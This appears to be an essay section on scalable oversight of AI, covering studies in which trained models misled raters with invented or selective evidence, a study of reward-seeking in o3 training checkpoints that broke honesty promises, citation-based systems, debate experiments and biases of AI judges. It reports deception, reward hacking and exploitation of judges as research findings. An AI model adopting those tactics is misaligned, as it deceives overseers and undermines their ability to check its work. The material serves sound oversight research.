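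The evaluators' comments suggested how the trained models had misled them. In the reading task, the models defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence and subtle reasoning errors. In the programming task, they wrote less readable code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at exposing a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance here, where nobody had set out to train for deception.

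The models were small even for 2024, and evaluators with more time would surely have made fewer mistakes. The programming reward also only approximated human approval, by checking whether a program passed the two simplest tests. But real raters work under time limits too, and stronger models give them harder answers to judge.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for the kind of model that aims at its grader's verdict. Its behaviour normally matches that of a model doing what its developer intends, so the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, had to separate the two:

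1. They took a version of OpenAI's o3 from partway through its training, before any safety training.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
3. They trained another copy on documents that implied the reverse.
4. They gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor.

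The copies would break the promise about equally often if the grader's wishes made no difference. With an earlier version, the copy that "believed" the grader rewarded completion broke it 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. With a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later versions also tended to side more with the grader across a set of coding tests, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

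These were unfinished versions of a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and the documents may have changed more than one belief. Still, the 9% figure should worry anyone who relies on track records. An overseer who tested that copy for honesty would have found it mostly honest, because it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The test would have shown little about how the copy would behave with a grader that couldn't recognize a lie.

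### Citations to help the rater

If raters approve wrong answers because they can't check them, one remedy is to make the model provide what raters need to check its answers. Two early systems cited sources largely for this reason.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser and had it answer questions, mostly from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. The software saved each quoted passage with the page's title and domain, and the model later wrote its answer from the saved passages. Raters then made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, each shown with its passages.

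The passages made the rater's task easier. Finding out whether a claim about lithium is *true* may take hours of research, and two raters may research it differently. Raters can judge much more easily whether three short passages *support* the claim, and they are more likely to agree. The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question, and the reward model selected one. Raters preferred the selected answer to one that a person had written with the same browser 56% of the time. They preferred it to the forum's top-voted answer 69% of the time, even with the references removed.

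But giving the rater an easier question also changes what the model is trained to do. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewarded models for picking references that raters would find convincing, whether or not they fairly reflected the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever a question assumed. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of something and make a wish, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. They also imagined a later model that could fill in web forms and edit Wikipedia to create the reference it needed. If a model ever happened to do this, training would probably reinforce it.

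*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system with a stricter requirement for evidence. The model had to quote word for word from a page found through Google. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. The quotation had to be "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true", without relying on the rater's other knowledge. Answers passed both tests on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for explanations. When the system declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions on which the reward model scored its answers lowest, the pass rates on the rest rose to 90% and 80%.

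The researchers then tried TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. When they compared the same answers with a list of correct and incorrect ones, they judged only 22.2% both true and informative. For example, GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted the company's slogan.

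The mistake about the slogan has a general cause. Hardly anyone writes that an energy drink does *not* make people grow wings, so a model that must quote something has little to quote for the true answer. Requiring quotations favours claims that somebody has written down. This works well for ibuprofen and lithium, because the regulator lists their interaction on the label. But when two drugs don't interact, nobody may have published that fact, and the only source may be an old case report suggesting that they do.

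Menick and colleagues gave the same warning about selective evidence. A rater may find a study convincing without knowing that several later studies failed to repeat its result. They suggested having a second system search for quotations against the claim.

### An opponent who can quote too

*AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes that two equally capable systems defend different answers while a weaker judge decides between them. Each debater has a chance to expose the other's false claims, so training systems to win should favour the truth if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

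The opponent's job is to give the judge reasons for doubt that the judge couldn't have found alone. Suppose one debater claims that ibuprofen is safe with lithium and correctly quotes the small average rise in lithium levels from the systematic review. The opponent can quote the label's advice on more frequent blood tests and point out that some patients' levels rise much more than the average. If a well-informed opponent has a strong incentive to attack a claim but doesn't, the judge also has some reason to accept it.

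In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate between people, many of them from New York University's debating team. Each question concerned a science-fiction story that the debaters had read and the judge hadn't. Debaters could show the judge short extracts, which the software highlighted to confirm they were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers had assigned the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the debaters with AI models. Their software checked each quotation against the story and marked it verified or unverified.

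| Experiment | Judge alone | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters, human judges | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters, human judges | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Judges could rarely work out the answers themselves, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. GPT-4 was a poor debater in 2023. It often repeated quotations, and it defended wrong answers so badly that judges recognized them as wrong more easily than when people defended them.

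A single human adviser quoted 402 characters of the story per round, compared with 362 for two debaters combined, and every extract was genuine. Judges still made more mistakes with the adviser. In 52% of those mistakes, the judge had failed to get a dishonest adviser to reveal the decisive passage. Genuine quotations didn't help much when the person choosing them wanted to mislead. In the debates, 46% of the judges' mistakes involved an honest debater who had overlooked useful evidence, which a better debater might have found.

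Khan and colleagues also made their models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. The AI judges became less accurate when advisers were more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were. In debates, this selection helped the debater on the right side more than the one on the wrong side. These results are directly relevant to training, which also selects for what convinces.

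This result depends on the check on quotations. Without it, as the researchers acknowledge, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. The check needs no judgement, because a program only has to compare two strings. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used the same safeguard and told its AI judges not to trust unverified quotations. In its tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. So some of debate's early success came from giving the judge evidence it lacked, and less from helping it reason.

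A short story is also an easy case because both debaters have read all of it and everyone accepts it as the final authority. In medicine, the opponent would have to search thousands of papers for the one that matters, and the judge might still have to decide which paper to believe.

### Debate results from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four ways for weaker systems to oversee stronger ones. For a given gap in ability, debate succeeded most often, but every method failed more often as the gap widened.

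In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems in which the judge could see everything. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model, the judge, decided whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no difference. Further rounds of argument added nothing in any pairing, so almost all the benefit came from a single independent critique.

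A pairing succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the failures, judges checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken, and merely summarized the disagreement. They treated the critic's objection as testimony, which left them with two sources to trust instead of one and no better way of choosing between them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but Goldman would have predicted this pattern, since a second opinion is worth little to someone who can't tell which opinion is better.

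In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five experiments and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, accuracy was about 50%. When a group of judges decided by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

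Debate clearly helped these judges, but they still chose the wrong one of two answers more than 40% of the time. Khan's human judges chose correctly 88% of the time. The tasks differ in several ways, including that Carro's debaters had no hidden text to draw verified quotations from. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

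A judge who hears all the relevant facts can also be swayed by how a debater presents them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device: extra length, professional jargon, a logical fallacy, or an early claim that framed the rest. The devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. The researchers had kept only debates in which the device swayed at least one AI judge, so an average debate would probably show a smaller effect. They couldn't establish an effect for any single device.

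True claims may have the smallest persuasive advantage over false ones when overseers are least able to judge the answer themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI systems were as persuasive for false claims as for true ones when the listener had little confidence either way. False claims did relatively worse with people who were already confident of the truth, but those people have the least need for tools for overseeing AI.

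Most of these experiments used debate only to judge answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used it to train a model, which is what Irving and his co-authors had in mind. A Google model solved mathematics problems while a weaker one judged the solutions and supplied the reward. Without a critic, the familiar pattern appeared: the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic trained to argue that solutions were wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers directly. The critic therefore closed

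(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The small gain in peak accuracy matters less than the fact that accuracy didn't collapse afterwards, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

In early trials, the judge favoured long arguments, so the critic's objections grew longer until it won almost every exchange, whether or not it was right. A 150-word limit stopped this but also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that a debater trained without a restriction like this will probably learn to exploit the judge. If the opponent is also trained on approval, its defeaters can be misleading too.

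### When the judge is another AI system

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models. These AI judges share some human weaknesses, even though they can read every cited page in seconds and so ought to check citations better than a hurried person. Researchers have measured biases towards answers that invoke authorities, long answers and fluent answers.

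Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave AI judges pairs of summaries and changed only the labels. Some labels misstated what kind of system had written each summary, while others were credible-looking but uninformative badges. The labels influenced the judges' verdicts, and the judges' explanations shifted to fit the labels. An overseer who read those explanations would have found plausible reasons for a preference that a badge had helped to produce. A citation the judge doesn't open could easily have the same effect as one of these badges.

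In the remedy they tested, the judge itself does the citing, before it has a verdict to defend. It first had to write notes on each summary, pointing to passages in the original text. It then gave scores that had to follow from these notes, which it could no longer change. This made the judges noticeably less sensitive to the labels.

AI judges can also give consistent verdicts while missing changes that matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when the researchers reworded a claim without changing its meaning, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when a small edit changed the correct verdict. They were better at noticing when a claim was extended to more cases than when it was stated more firmly. For lithium, such a judge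 would be more likely to object if "raised levels in these inpatients" became "raises levels in everyone" than if "may raise levels" became "substantially and consistently raises levels". Yet the second kind of change can turn a sensible warning into a false alarm, and either sentence would still cite a real study on the right subject.

Overseers may eventually want AI to judge research, where no answer key exists. Suppose a developer shows a model 100 pairs of AI safety proposals and asks which proposal in each pair experts rated as better, and the model agrees with the experts on 60. Tossing a coin would match the experts on between about 40 and 60 pairs 95% of the time, so the result would be only weak evidence that the model can do the task.

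A higher score could also be hard to interpret. If other experts matched the labels only about three-quarters of the time, the labels would be partly a matter of opinion, and a model that agreed with all of them might only have learned the tastes of the experts who assigned them. The model's record in mathematics and programming wouldn't establish its reliability here either, because a program can check many of the answers in those subjects. The reductionist would again have to rely on a track record built on different kinds of questions.

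### Which citations help an overseer

A citation raises a model's score without helping the overseer when raters reward features the model can supply equally well for a false claim, such as the number of references, the prestige of the journals or the presence of links. Rewarding these features teaches the model to add them. In the earlier Bayesian example, this training pushes the likelihood ratio of an unopened citation towards 1.

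An exact quotation that software has checked against its source is more useful, because it shows the overseer that the source contains those words. This rules out fabricated references and misquotations. An opponent that can produce its own verified quotations helps counter selective evidence, which Nakano and Menick both warned about. But the opponent has to be good enough to find the missing evidence, and the judge has to check its objections as well as the original claim.

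Overseers can also open a few citations with proper expertise and make failures costly. Suppose that a misleading citation earns an answer one extra point if nobody examines it and costs it *c* points if an expert does. If experts examine a share *q* of citations, a misleading citation gains on average

(1 − q) − qc

points, so it stops paying only when *c* is greater than (1 − q)/q. With one citation in ten examined, the penalty must exceed 9 points, and with one in a hundred, 99. The scheme needs few experts, but they must be able to recognize a misleading citation. A layperson could confirm that a quoted sentence about lithium appears in a study, while a pharmacologist might know that five later studies contradict it.

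The rater who preferred the reassuring reply could have used all three methods. Software would have confirmed that the three studies contained the quoted words, and an opponent would have quoted the label. A pharmacist would occasionally have graded the same kind of answer, giving the developer a track record on drug interactions rather than on questions the rater could already answer. These methods work for drug interactions because there are pharmacists to consult and patients' blood can be tested. An overseer judging a proposal to make future AI systems safe may have no label to quote and no expert whose judgement anyone has been able to test.
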